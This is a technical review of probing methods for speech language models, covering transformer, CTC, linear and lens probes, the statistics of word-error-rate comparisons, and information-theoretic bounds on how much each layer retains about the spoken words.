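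*Seeds Before Objectives* (2026), a study of speech recognition for Garhwali, a language of northern India, describes its probe in just one sentence, as a single linear layer with 67,650 parameters, trained with the CTC loss and the AdamW optimiser for five epochs. It also calls the results exploratory because they come from a single training run.

At least three different designs fit the words "2-layer transformer", and they would not measure quite the same thing.

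A per-token probe outputs one token for each hidden state. This suits BLSP-KD, whose adapter is supposed to produce one vector per token, and *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) includes a linear version for other speech models. But the probe can't output more tokens than the adapter produces vectors. If the adapter produces five vectors for the six-word sentence "She put the red cup down", at least one word will be wrong. If the adapter rescaled its weights on the test recordings, as it does in training, its output would reveal how many tokens the transcript should have. The paper doesn't say whether that happened in the probing experiment.

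A per-token transformer can also use several vectors for each decision, because its attention combines information across positions. It may predict "cup" partly from the hidden states for "red" and "down". As with the attention in the adapter, this makes it harder to tell where a word is stored.

A CTC probe allows for more hidden states than output symbols. At each hidden state it predicts either a symbol or a blank. To get the transcript, one merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. With five hidden states and "–" for the blank, both "c c – u p" and "c – u p p" become "cup". The loss raises the total probability of all the sequences that lead to the right answer:

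$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sum_{\pi \to \mathbf{x}} \; \prod_{t} p(\pi_t \mid \mathbf{h})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the sequence of hidden states, $\mathbf{x}$ is the transcript, and $\pi$ runs over every sequence of symbols and blanks that collapses to $\mathbf{x}$. Training doesn't require labels showing which hidden state belongs to which letter.

This design is a poor fit for BLSP-KD. The example sentence has 24 characters, counting spaces, but the adapter produces only about six vectors, and a CTC probe can't output more symbols than it has hidden states. The probe would have to predict whole tokens, and even then it would have no spare vectors for the blanks that CTC needs between repeated tokens, as in "very very." If the adapter produced one vector too few, no sequence of predictions would collapse to the correct transcript.

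An autoregressive probe generates the transcript from left to right, basing each prediction on the hidden states and the words it has already generated. It can therefore learn from the training transcripts which words tend to follow others. If the hidden states don't clearly distinguish "cup" from "cub", a probe that has just generated "She put the red" will probably choose "cup". If the speaker did say "cup", the WER counts the word as recovered, even though the hidden states alone didn't identify it.

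Guessing of this kind can't produce a 4% error rate by itself. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech model's projector from scratch on too little data. The language model wrote fluent transcripts unrelated to the audio, and the WER was above 100%. But knowledge of likely word sequences can correct occasional errors, and a lead of 1.2 points is only about one word in 80.

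Many probes in speech research get this kind of help by design. The transcript test in *SUPERB* (2021), a benchmark for speech encoders, trains a two-layer recurrent network with the CTC loss on characters. A separate language model, which scores each word based on the three before it, then helps choose the final transcript. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Models via Text-Based LLMS* (2025) follows the same method. This is reasonable for comparing encoders, since they all get the same help, but it is less suitable for measuring how many exact words one model has kept.

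A much weaker probe shows how much the design matters. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) trained a linear CTC probe on hidden states from 800 recordings and measured the share of characters it recovered from 200 held-out recordings. At layer 0, it recovered 50% for the speech language model Qwen2-Audio and 3% for another one, Ultravox. Billa also probed Whisper as a control, and the best layer in the results table gave only 26%. Whisper's hidden states certainly allow a good transcript, but a linear map trained on 800 recordings couldn't extract it. A low score from a weak probe is therefore poor evidence that the words are missing, and Billa's percentages can't be compared with BLSP-KD's 4.2% as measures of how much each model kept.

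### How large two layers can be

"Two layers" sounds small, and next to a language model with seven billion parameters it is. But the number of parameters grows with the square of the probe's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each position. In a standard transformer layer of width $d$, attention has four weight matrices of size $d \times d$. The feed-forward part has two more, each four times as large. Ignoring a few small terms, two layers have

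$$2 \times (4d^2 + 8d^2) = 24d^2$$

parameters. Two widths would be natural choices here. One is 1,280, the width of the Whisper encoder whose design the adapter copies. The other is 4,096, the width of Qwen-7B's hidden states, which would let the probe take them in without shrinking them first. The last column of the table adds the layer that turns each vector into a choice among the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, in case the probe had one of its own.

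| Width of the probe | Two transformer layers | Output layer over Qwen's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6 million | 78 million |
| 1,280 | 39 million | 195 million |
| 4,096 | 403 million | 623 million |

An autoregressive probe would be larger still, because each layer needs a second attention block to read the hidden states. Its two layers would total about 52 million parameters at width 1,280 and 537 million at width 4,096. A probe that outputs characters, however, needs only a very small output layer.

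By the same formula, the eight transformer layers of BLSP-KD's adapter have about 157 million parameters, if they are as wide as Whisper's encoder. A probe of width 1,280 would be a quarter of that size and can fairly be described as a modest network that reads out what the adapter preserved. A probe of width 4,096 would be two and a half times as large as the adapter, so it would have more capacity to learn speech recognition than the adapter itself, which Wang and colleagues trained on 3,000 hours of speech.

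The narrower probe would be an ordinary size for the field. The recurrent network in *SUPERB* also has roughly 40 million parameters, calculated from its two layers of 1,024 units in each direction. Both are hundreds of times larger than the linear probe in *Seeds Before Objectives*.

A larger probe can be useful for testing whether the words are recoverable at all, because it is less likely to miss them. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* recommends larger networks in several situations. But a good score from a larger probe is weaker evidence that the hidden states represent the words directly. A reader of the BLSP-KD paper can't tell how large its probe is without knowing its width, which could change the size by a factor of ten or more.

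### Whether the layers really differ

For the input-KL model, the error rate is 4.6% at layer 0, 4.3% in the middle and 4.4% at the end. A difference of 0.1 points is about 53 words on test-clean, or one word in every 50 recordings. Because of rounding, two scores printed as 4.3 and 4.4 could be almost identical or nearly 0.2 points apart.

Chance in the choice of test recordings adds more uncertainty. If every word were an independent trial with a 4.3% risk of error, the standard error would be

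$$\sqrt{\frac{0.043 \times 0.957}{52{,}576}} \approx 0.0009$$

or 0.09 points, and a 95% interval would extend about 0.17 points either way. That is too optimistic, because errors come in clusters. One mumbled sentence can produce five of them.

Bootstrapping gives a more realistic interval by recomputing the WER thousands of times on recordings drawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) did this for a small Whisper model on 1,500 clean recordings and found a WER of 5.20%, with a 95% interval from 4.69% to 5.78%. If the 2,620 recordings in test-clean vary about as much, the interval there would extend roughly 0.4 points either way, which is more than the difference in WER between the best and worst layers.

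Errors also tend to be correlated across recordings by the same speaker. Test-clean has only 40 speakers, with about eight minutes each (Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal, 2025, *Quantizing Whisper*). Liu and Peng (2019, *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*) calculated confidence intervals for the difference between two recognisers, which is also the kind of interval needed to compare layers. When they kept related recordings together while resampling, the intervals became about 1.5 times as wide for conversations and twice as wide for meetings. Errors may be less correlated in audiobooks, such as those in test-clean.

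Comparing layers is easier than estimating a single error rate because all the probes processed the same recordings, so differences in sentence difficulty largely cancel out. Researchers can test such paired differences, for example with the matched-pairs test in the standard scoring software that *SpliceOut* (2021) used. Such a test requires each probe's errors on each recording, but Wang and colleagues report only totals.

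Even without those details, one can work out how similar the probes' errors would have to be for the difference to be significant. Errors that both probes make don't affect the difference. If $m$ errors are made by only one of the probes, the difference has a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{m}$ words, so a difference of 53 words is significant at the 95% level only if $m$ is below about 730. Two probes with WERs of 4.3% and 4.4% make almost 4,600 errors together, so at least about 84% of each probe's errors would have to be shared. That is possible, since both use the same model's hidden states, but nobody outside the project can check it.

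The drop from 4.6% at layer 0 to 4.3% at layer 16 is a difference of about 158 words. If errors were independent, this would be just significant even if the two probes had no errors in common. If clustering doubles the standard error, the probes would need to share about 65% of their errors for the drop to be significant. There may therefore be a small real improvement after layer 0. The 0.1-point differences among the later layers are too small to interpret, but they don't prove that those layers are equal, because overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence (*Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes*, 2026).

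Probe scores also vary by chance because each comes from a separately trained network, and training normally involves random starting weights and a random order of examples. In *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech*, van den Berg, Ramabhadran and Picheny (2016) trained the same recogniser 50 times with different random numbers and got WERs from 15.6% to 17.1%. They also calculated that if one of their networks were compared with a retrained copy of itself as though the copy were a new method, the copy would come out significantly better 35% of the time in a matched-pairs test at the 95% level.

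Modern systems can vary much less between training runs. The six runs that Ginjala and colleagues compared differed by only 0.04 points on clean LibriSpeech recordings, although they differed by 8.57 points on Common Voice. But those runs all started from the same trained weights, whereas a new probe usually starts from random ones. The spread that van den Berg and colleagues found would be about 0.4 points if scaled down to an error rate of 4.3%, which is again more than the range between the layers. Training three or four probes per layer would show whether their spread is closer to 0.04 or 0.4 points.

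None of this casts doubt on the large gap between the two single-loss versions, which is 2.3 points at layer 0, or about 1,200 words. That is around 15 standard errors if the probes share no mistakes, and more than seven if clustering doubles the standard error. The 1.2-point lead over the recogniser is also too large to be explained by the choice of test recordings. More recordings wouldn't make that comparison fairer, because the probed system would still have two more trained layers.

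## Reading words with linear probes and with the model's own vocabulary

A probe with two transformer layers can do part of the recognition itself, so BLSP-KD's low error rates don't show how directly its hidden states represent the words. Researchers have tried three weaker methods on other speech language models. One is the linear probe, which can only multiply the numbers in a hidden state by fixed weights and add them up. The other two, the logit lens and the latent lens, need no training on speech. If one of these methods finds the right word, the hidden state already represented that word in a fairly simple form. If it doesn't, the word may be missing from the hidden state or stored in a form the method can't read.

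### What each method can detect

For each word $v$ on its list, a linear probe computes a score from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$,

$$\text{score}(v) = \mathbf{a}_v \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_v$$

and predicts the word with the highest score. Training sets the weights $\mathbf{a}_v$ and $b_v$. The probe can use any pattern that a weighted sum can detect, whether or not the speech model itself uses it, but it misses patterns that depend on how several numbers combine.

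Suppose a model stores the difference between "cup" and "cub" in two numbers, each 1 or −1, that are equal for "cup" and unequal for "cub". A linear probe would need a weighted sum $a_1h_1 + a_2h_2 + b$ that is positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sums for the two "cup" cases add up to $2b$, and so do the sums for the two "cub" cases, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore separate the two words, although a probe with one small hidden layer could easily learn to.

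The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text models, uses the model's own output layer in place of a trained probe. Normally the model applies this layer only to its last hidden states, to predict the next token. The logit lens applies it to the hidden state at any position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)}(v \mid i) = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(W_{\text{out}}\,\operatorname{Norm}\big(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}\big)\right)_v$$

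$W_{\text{out}}$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, $\operatorname{Norm}$ rescales the hidden state as the model does before its output layer, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *AudioLens* (2025) explains that this works because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, which can make a token more probable well before the last layer.

The logit lens finds only words that the hidden state represents in the format of the output layer. In a toy model whose hidden states have just two numbers, a large second number might mean that "down" is likely to come next. If the state is (0.2, 3) after "cup" and (−0.2, 3) after "mug", the logit lens gives "down" both times, but a linear probe can tell the two words apart by the sign of the first number.

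The output layer predicts the next token, so the logit lens often shows predictions of what the speaker will say next. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives examples from a model that can listen and speak at the same time. While the user was saying "their", the middle layers decoded to "own" and "pro", and the user's next word was "pros". At "and", they decoded to "con" and "cons" before the user said "cons".

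BLSP-KD's input KL loss trains the last layer to predict the next word, so the logit lens on that layer should strongly favor likely next words. After "She put the red cup", for example, it should give "on", "down" or "back", but not "cup". Yet the transformer probe recovered about 96% of the spoken words from that layer.

The latent lens compares speech with text inside the same model. Researchers run written sentences through the model and average the hidden states for each word, separately at every layer. Given a hidden state from speech, they then rank the words by cosine similarity:

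$$\operatorname{sim}^{(\ell)}(w, i) = \cos\!\left(\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)},\, \mathbf{m}_w^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{m}_w^{(\ell)}$ is the average for word $w$ at layer $\ell$. The latent lens can find "cup" if the spoken word has roughly the same hidden state as the written one, even in a layer where neither matches the output format. It fails if the model represents spoken words differently from written ones.

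### Models trained on mixed speech and text

In June 2026, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi applied all three methods to the same models in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*. Unlike BLSP-KD, these models treat speech as a second kind of token. A network called mHuBERT, which learns from audio without transcripts, turns the recording into vectors, and a clustering step replaces each vector with the nearest of 500 sound units. The language model's vocabulary contains both the sound units and ordinary text tokens, and the model learns only to predict the next token.

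Part of the training data is interleaved, which means that some words of a sentence appear as text and others as sound units. A training sequence might contain the text "She put the", then the sound units for "red cup", then the text "down". Knowing which words the sound units stand for helps the model predict "down". But each word appears in only one form, so the model never has to transcribe speech it has just received.

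This is a cleaner test than BLSP-KD because the speech encoder doesn't come from a speech recogniser and no teacher model reads the transcript of the same words. Transcripts still played a part, since Sternberg and colleagues used Whisper to find where each word begins and ends before mixing the two kinds of token.

They tested the models on 282 short prompts read by a synthetic voice, such as "The capital of France is", and on 2,100 natural recordings, 300 from each of seven collections. They trained the linear probes on 5 million speech positions from one of those collections, People's Speech, which is roughly 800,000 spoken words at about six positions per word. Each layer had its own probe, with the 10,000 most common text tokens and all the test words as possible answers. At the main model's width of 3,072, each probe has about 31 million weights, nearly as many as a two-layer transformer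 of width 1,280. But a linear probe can't combine positions or detect patterns like the one for "cup" and "cub".

The table gives the percentage of words recovered from natural speech. The numbers in parentheses are for the next word, which the speaker had not yet said.

| Model | Logit lens | Latent lens | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, one third interleaved data (main model) | 71.7 (27.1) | 40.3 (20.0) | 89.4 (57.4) |
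| Llama-3.2-3B, two thirds interleaved data | 57.7 (17.4) | 51.7 (28.2) | 87.7 (58.5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, one third interleaved data | 40.8 (16.5) | 43.6 (28.9) | 88.0 (56.7) |

The three linear probe scores are within two points of each other, but the logit lens scores differ by 31 points, and the latent lens puts the main model last. So the models seem to hold about the same number of words in a linearly readable form, but differ a lot in how closely that form resembles text. With the logit lens alone, the Qwen model would appear to recognise far fewer words.

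### How lenient the recall figures are

These percentages are Recall@10 figures and are not comparable to one minus the WER. Sternberg and colleagues count a word as recovered if it is among the ten highest-ranked candidates at any position within the word and at any layer. A typical word spans six positions, and the main model has 28 layers plus its input, so a typical word has about 170 chances to appear in a top-ten list. If the tokeniser splits a word into several pieces, only the first piece has to match.

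Stricter rules lower the figures considerably. On the synthetic prompts, the logit lens found 61.9% of words for the main model under the lenient rule, but only 37.2% were ever the top candidate. The top-ten figure fell to 33.9% when only the last position of each word counted, and to 9.2% when only the first did. All of these figures count a hit at any layer. Of the words found at all, 37.7% stayed in the top ten for at least five layers in a row, which is fewer than a quarter of all words.

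To check whether this leniency alone could produce the results, Sternberg and colleagues applied the same scoring rule to 20 other words for each spoken word, all about as common in written text as the spoken one. On natural speech, the main model's average for these comparison words was 6.3% with the latent lens and 8.2% with the linear probe, compared with 40.3% and 89.4% for the spoken words. Neither the many chances per word nor a preference for common words can explain such a large gap.

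However, this control doesn't rule out guessing from context. "Cup" fits after "She put the red", but a random word of the same frequency usually doesn't. The next-word scores give an idea of how much a model can guess. The main model's linear probe had the right next word among its ten candidates 57.4% of the time, before the speaker had said it. Some of the 89.4% for current words could therefore come from context. The next-word figure may be a little too high, because word boundaries are imprecise and the sound of the next word can begin early.

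The probe's training data probably helped too. The probe got the next word right 70.9% of the time on People's Speech, where its training positions came from, and between 39.4% and 57.6% of the time on the other six collections.

Recordings of a single word give better evidence that the hidden states reflect the sound, because the model has no earlier words to predict from. With the logit lens, "teacher" first decoded to "tea", then "teach", then "teacher". "White" first decoded to "why". "Lime" first decoded to "lie" and finally to "line", which is wrong but sounds similar. A model that kept only the gist would be more likely to confuse "lime" with "lemon".

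### Which training makes the words look like text

Sternberg and colleagues also compared versions of Llama-3.2-3B with different starting weights and training data. For this comparison, they used only the logit lens and the synthetic prompts. "Pretrained" means the model had learned from text before it received any speech.

| Starting weights | Training data | In top 1 | In top 10 | In top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
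| Pretrained (main model) | One third interleaved | 37.2 | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| Pretrained (retrained version) | One third interleaved | 32.7 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Pretrained | Two thirds interleaved | 27.3 | 49.1 | 65.0 |
| Pretrained | Five sixths interleaved | 0.0 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
| Pretrained | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.2 | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| Pretrained | Speech only | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Random | Speech and text, not interleaved | 0.0 | 5.8 | 25.3 |
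| Random | One third interleaved | 0.0 | 2.2 | 15.6 |

Every model that lacked either pretraining or interleaved data had a top-ten score under 6%. The model with five sixths interleaved data had both but scored only 2.7%. Sternberg and colleagues suggest that so much interleaving leaves too little pure speech and pure text in the training data. The main model came from an earlier project, and their own version with the same share of interleaved data scored 13 percentage points lower, so smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

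The low-scoring models may still have kept the words. All eight models received the same kind of sound units. At layer 0, a model looks up a vector for each unit, so as long as the 500 vectors differ, the speech-only model's input identifies the words as well as the main model's does. Later layers could have discarded the words, but the logit lens can't test this because it detects words only when they take the form of text tokens. Linear probes on the low-scoring models would help show whether the words were still there.

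Models that show more of the text-like form also tend to do better on a test of facts. Sternberg and colleagues checked whether each model gave a true sentence, such as "The color of a banana is yellow", a higher probability than a false one, such as "The color of a banana is red". Across models, the rank correlation between the score on this test and the logit lens score was 0.70. But pretraining on text also exposes a model to more facts, so it could raise both scores without one causing the other.

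### Two models that can transcribe

Billa used linear probes and the logit lens on Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, two models closer in design to BLSP-KD. Whether the results apply to models without transcription training depends on how these two were trained.

Ultravox, developed by Fixie.ai, closely resembles BLSP-KD. *Model Card for Ultravox* describes the version that Billa tested. Fixie.ai froze the language model and trained the adapter and a Whisper encoder so that the model's predictions matched those of the text model. The training data included speech recognition datasets with continuations written by Llama, speech translation data, and noise recordings. Fixie.ai's public training guide, *Ultravox*, asks users who add their own data to supply at least a recording and a continuation, but not a transcription target. The model card doesn't list transcription as a training task or rule it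 out. It reports a WER of 2.09% on LibriSpeech, much lower than BLSP-KD's 9.5% when asked to repeat the words.

Qwen2-Audio almost certainly had transcription training. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training on many tasks with typed prompts and reports a word error rate of 1.6% on LibriSpeech test-clean. It also notes that the model's speech recognition score on Common Voice isn't "zero-shot", which implies that the model had trained on that collection. *Qwen-Audio* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists 30,000 hours of speech recognition data for the previous model, and Qwen2-Audio had a larger training set.

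Billa applied the linear CTC probes to nine layers of each model, with the Whisper encoder as a control. The "CTC" columns give the percentage of characters the probe recovered. For Whisper, the layers are encoder layers.

| Layer | Ultravox, CTC | Ultravox, logit lens | Qwen2-Audio, CTC | Qwen2-Audio, logit lens | Whisper, CTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.0 | 50 | 0.2 | 26 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 49 | 0.5 | 19 |
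| 16 | 7 | 1.2 | 51 | 1.3 | 16 |
| 24 | 11 | 14.9 | 43 | 13.5 | 19 |
| 31 | 20 | 34.2 | 29 | 21.8 | 26 |

The logit lens columns instead show the percentage of decoded tokens that occur anywhere in the transcript. Word order doesn't affect this score, and neither do missing words. If the speaker said "She put the red cup down" and the logit lens gave "cup the red", the score would be 100%. One of Ultravox's better results was "the House of Commons in July" for a sentence that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992". Most of those tokens count as correct, but the date is wrong. The two logit lens columns also can't be compared with each other, because Billa decoded only the audio positions for Ultravox but every position for Qwen2-Audio.

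Ultravox, like Whisper, transcribes accurately despite low CTC scores. Its word error rate is about 2%, although the linear probe never recovered more than 20% of the characters at any layer in the table. The words must still be present at layer 0, where the score was 3%, because all the information Ultravox uses from the recording passes through that layer.

The CTC probes had only 800 training recordings and, unlike the probes in Sternberg and colleagues' study, weren't given the position of each word. CTC can also output at most one character per input vector. This shouldn't matter much for Qwen2-Audio, which receives 25 vectors per second, since ordinary English has around 15 characters per second. An adapter that produced fewer than 15 vectors per second would cap the score, whatever the vectors contained. That could lower Ultravox's scores overall, but it couldn't explain why they rise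 between layers, since every layer has the same number of positions.

Billa interprets the difference between the two models to mean that Qwen2-Audio's encoder transcribes the speech and passes the result to the language model, while Ultravox's language model builds up the text gradually. That fits the columns, but a linear probe is not enough to support it, because Ultravox's layers may instead be turning words that are already recoverable into a simpler form. There is weak evidence for this from a second linear probe, which predicted how often each letter occurs in the sentence. It did better at layer 8 of Ultravox than at layer 0, although the CTC probe recovered nothing at layer 8.

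Billa also attributes Qwen2-Audio's high score at layer 0 to cross-attention between the encoder and the language model. Chu and colleagues describe no cross-attention, only a Whisper encoder whose output is pooled to half its length. A simpler explanation is that Chu and colleagues trained the encoder further on the model's tasks, including transcription, which could well make characters easier to read from the encoder's output.

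In Qwen2-Audio's later layers, from layer 16 to layer 31, the CTC score falls from 51% to 29% while the logit lens score rises from 1.3% to 21.8%. The model is probably changing how it represents the words, so neither score alone shows whether words are being lost or appearing for the first time.

### Adapter outputs that look like nonsense

The most direct way to read an adapter's output is to replace each vector with the nearest token embedding in the language model's vocabulary. This should work fairly well for a model like DiVA, whose training pulls speech vectors towards those embeddings, but it can fail completely for other models, even ones that transcribe accurately.

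Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Modality Gap*, trained a speech recogniser with the SLAM-ASR design, which connects a speech encoder to a small Qwen language model through an adapter. Its word error rate on LibriSpeech test-clean was 3.78%. They then looked up the tokens nearest to the vectors that the adapter passed to the language model for the sentence "Tourism is becoming more popular in Burkina Faso". These included programming terms such as "getColumnModel", several unrelated Chinese characters and the word "instance" over and over. The language model correctly wrote "is becoming more popular in" from the same vectors and misspelled the other three words.

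They also built a version whose adapter can only output a mixture of token embeddings, weighted by similarity. For the same sentence, the nearest tokens included fragments like "TUURI", "BE", "COM" and "POPOP", which roughly follow the sound. This model's WER on test-clean was 3.74%, almost the same as the first model's. On Common Voice recordings, which differ from the audiobooks used in training, its error rate was 29.0%, compared with 46.1% for the first model.

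The lookup covered only one sentence, so it can't show how common such nonsense is. But one case is enough to show that the language model can recognise a word even when the vector isn't near the right token. In both versions, Yang and colleagues also trained small additions to the language model, which could have helped it interpret unusual vectors. These additions weren't necessary for accuracy on the audiobooks, because a SLAM-ASR version with a completely frozen language model had a WER of 3.73%.

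### Why BLSP-KD's profile is flat

BLSP-KD's probe error rate hardly changes across layers, whereas Ultravox's CTC score rises and Qwen2-Audio's falls. In the interleaved models, the logit lens finds most words in the middle layers and few near the end. These results can all be correct because the models and methods differ.

The models differ in how much of a word each vector covers. At layer 0 of an interleaved model, a vector represents a single sound unit, and a typical word consists of six. A linear probe that receives one vector at a time can give at most 500 different answers there, one for each unit, however many words the speakers use. The language model's attention layers then combine information from several positions, so the probe's score can rise without any new information about the recording. BLSP-KD's adapter has already combined information across positions, using eight transformer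 layers, and produces roughly one vector per token. Its probe can also combine positions itself, so it depends less on the language model's layers.

The models also predict different things. The interleaved models usually have to continue speech with more speech, so their last layers must produce sound units. Sternberg and colleagues found that, in the main model, text tokens had most of the probability from about layer 2 to layer 25, and sound units had most of it again in the last three layers. The words drop out of the top ten as the model shifts to sound output. BLSP-KD produces only text, so its last layers don't have to make that shift.

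Finally, a two-layer transformer probe trained separately for each layer can adapt to the form the words take in that layer. If one layer stores "cup" in a single direction and another stores it in a combination of several numbers, the probe may recover it equally well from both. The flat profile therefore shows that a probe of that size can still recover the words, but their form could change considerably from layer to layer. A linear probe on the same hidden states might give a profile as steep as Ultravox's, and the logit lens would probably show next-word predictions growing stronger towards the last layer.

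## What a low word error rate says about the information in each layer

The probes on BLSP-KD made about as many errors at layer 32 as at layer 0. An error rate depends on the probe as well as on the hidden states, so it measures the information in the hidden states only indirectly. By information theory, a low error rate limits how much uncertainty about the words can remain once the hidden states are known, and a simple theorem limits how that uncertainty can change from layer to layer.

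### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone would need, on average, to find out which word the speaker said. A choice between two equally likely words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 20,000 equally likely words has 14.3 bits. Real words differ greatly in frequency, which makes them easier to guess and lowers the entropy. For a word $W$ with probabilities $p(w)$,

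$$H(W) = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

The conditional entropy $H(W \mid \mathbf{h})$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the hidden states $\mathbf{h}$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how much the hidden states reduce the uncertainty:

$$I(W;\mathbf{h}) = H(W) - H(W \mid \mathbf{h})$$

If "cup" and "cub" are equally likely, the mutual information between the word and the hidden states is 1 bit when the hidden states always distinguish the two words, and zero when the hidden states are the same for both.

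### From an error rate to a bound

Nobody can calculate $H(W \mid \mathbf{h})$ directly for a real model, because that would require the probability of every word given every possible set of hidden states. Fano's inequality gives an upper limit from the error rate of any reader, such as a probe. If the reader picks one of $|V|$ possible words and is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$H(W \mid \mathbf{h}) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|V|-1)$$

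where $H_2(P_e) = -P_e\log_2 P_e - (1-P_e)\log_2(1-P_e)$. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain the two terms as two questions. Someone who has the probe's answer first asks whether it is right. With an error rate of 4.2%, this question is worth 0.25 bits. If the answer is wrong, the next question is which of the other words is correct. With 20,000 possible words this takes up to 14.3 bits, but it comes up only 4.2% of the time, so it adds 0.60 bits. The total is 0.85 bits per word, a little less than the uncertainty between two equally likely words.

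The table applies the same calculation to three of BLSP-KD's scores. The last column uses 200,000 words, the size of a standard LibriSpeech vocabulary.

| Score | Error rate | Most uncertainty left, 20,000 words | Most uncertainty left, 200,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, both losses, layer 32 | 4.2% | 0.85 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Probe, response KL loss, layer 0 | 6.9% | 1.35 bits | 1.58 bits |
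| Prompted transcription, both losses | 9.5% | 1.81 bits | 2.13 bits |

The first and last rows describe the same model. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't conflict, and the lower one is more informative.

The calculation is simplified, because Fano's inequality assumes one guess per word, whereas the WER also counts inserted and deleted words. Correcting a transcript with substitutions, insertions and deletions requires knowing where each error is, what kind it is and which word, if any, belongs there. By a rough count, accounting for all three kinds of error adds less than 0.1 bits per word to the 0.85.

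Errors also cluster, so a low average can hide a few recordings in which most of the words are lost. If a tenth of the recordings contained all of the errors, the probe would get 42% of the words in those recordings wrong. The limit would be 7.0 bits per word there and zero in the rest. The average would be 0.70 bits, so 0.85 is still a valid limit on the average.

The real uncertainty is probably well below the limit, because the formula allows for the worst case, in which a wrong answer gives no hint of the right one. When a probe wrongly outputs "cap", the right word is probably one of a few that sound similar. If every error left ten equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.4 bits per word. Ho and Verdú, in *On the interplay between conditional entropy and error probability*, show that Fano's limit can be looser than necessary when word frequencies are known,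 and they derive a tighter one.

### How much could come from context

Context makes most of the 20,000 words very unlikely, so a reader who knows English but hasn't heard the recording has less than 14.3 bits of uncertainty. To find out what the hidden states supply, one has to start from that smaller uncertainty.

*Language Modeling with Deep Transformers* (Irie, Zeyer and colleagues, 2019) tested text models that predict each word in LibriSpeech from the earlier words in the sentence. The best model had a perplexity of 57.6 on the test-clean transcripts, or 5.85 bits per word, which means its predictions were as uncertain as a choice among 57.6 equally likely words. A much simpler model that used only the three preceding words had a perplexity of 158.1, or 7.3 bits per word.

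At 5.85 bits per word, a 20-word sentence has about 117 bits of uncertainty. Given the probe's transcript, at most about 20 bits remain, using the limit for a 200,000-word vocabulary. The hidden states would therefore have to supply at least about 97 bits. Because this calculation uses whole sentences, it also holds for a probe that uses words on both sides of a gap. The sentence's total uncertainty is the same whatever order its words are predicted in.

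However, 5.85 bits is one model's uncertainty, and a better model would need less information from the recording. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that language models' uncertainty about web text keeps falling as they get more context, up to about 10,000 characters. A probe that receives one short recording at a time has much less context than that. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) tried to estimate the entropy of English directly, rather than measure a model's performance. On another large collection of text, its estimate was 3.46 bits per word given the three preceding words, when the best models' uncertainty was about 4.55 bits. Even at 3.46 bits per word, the hidden states would have to supply about 49 bits per 20-word sentence.

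Fano's inequality also gives a minimum error rate for guessing words without the hidden states. With 3.46 bits of uncertainty per word and 200,000 possible words, anyone guessing each word from the preceding ones would get at least 16% wrong. With 5.85 bits, they would get at least 28% wrong.

Context can still remove many errors when a reader has partial evidence. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) restricted a speech recogniser's encoder to 0.3-second windows, which raised its average WER on the harder LibriSpeech recordings to 40.83%. Adding a separate language model lowered it to 18.05%. When the whole recording was available, adding the language model only reduced the WER from 5.00% to 3.88%, a relative reduction of 22%.

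A 22% reduction would lower the word error rate of BLSP-KD's comparable recogniser from 5.4% to 4.2%, the same as the best probe's. That may be a coincidence, since the language model in this experiment learned from about 800 million words, and a probe trained only on transcripts would know much less about which words go together. But better guessing from context could explain the probe's whole lead over the recogniser.

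### Information cannot grow with depth

The data processing inequality applies to any chain of processing steps, such as the one from the audio through BLSP-KD's encoder and adapter to the layers of its language model. If each step depends on the words only through the step before it, then no step can have more information about the words than the one before. With $W$ now standing for the whole sentence, $\mathbf{e}$ for the encoder's output and $\mathbf{h}^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden states at layer $\ell$,

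$$I(W;\text{audio}) \ge I(W;\mathbf{e}) \ge I(W;\mathbf{h}^{(0)}) \ge \dots \ge I(W;\mathbf{h}^{(32)})$$

This holds if the typed instruction is the same for every recording, since an instruction that mentioned some of the spoken words would add information from outside the chain. The inequality also applies to the hidden states at all positions together, but a single position can gain information from one layer to the next, for example when attention copies something about "red" to the position for "cup".

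The inequality must hold here because connecting the layer 32 probe to layer 0 through the 32 frozen layers produces a probe of layer 0 with a 4.2% error rate. Layer 0 must therefore contain enough information to achieve that rate, even though the probe that Wang and colleagues trained on it had a 4.3% error rate.

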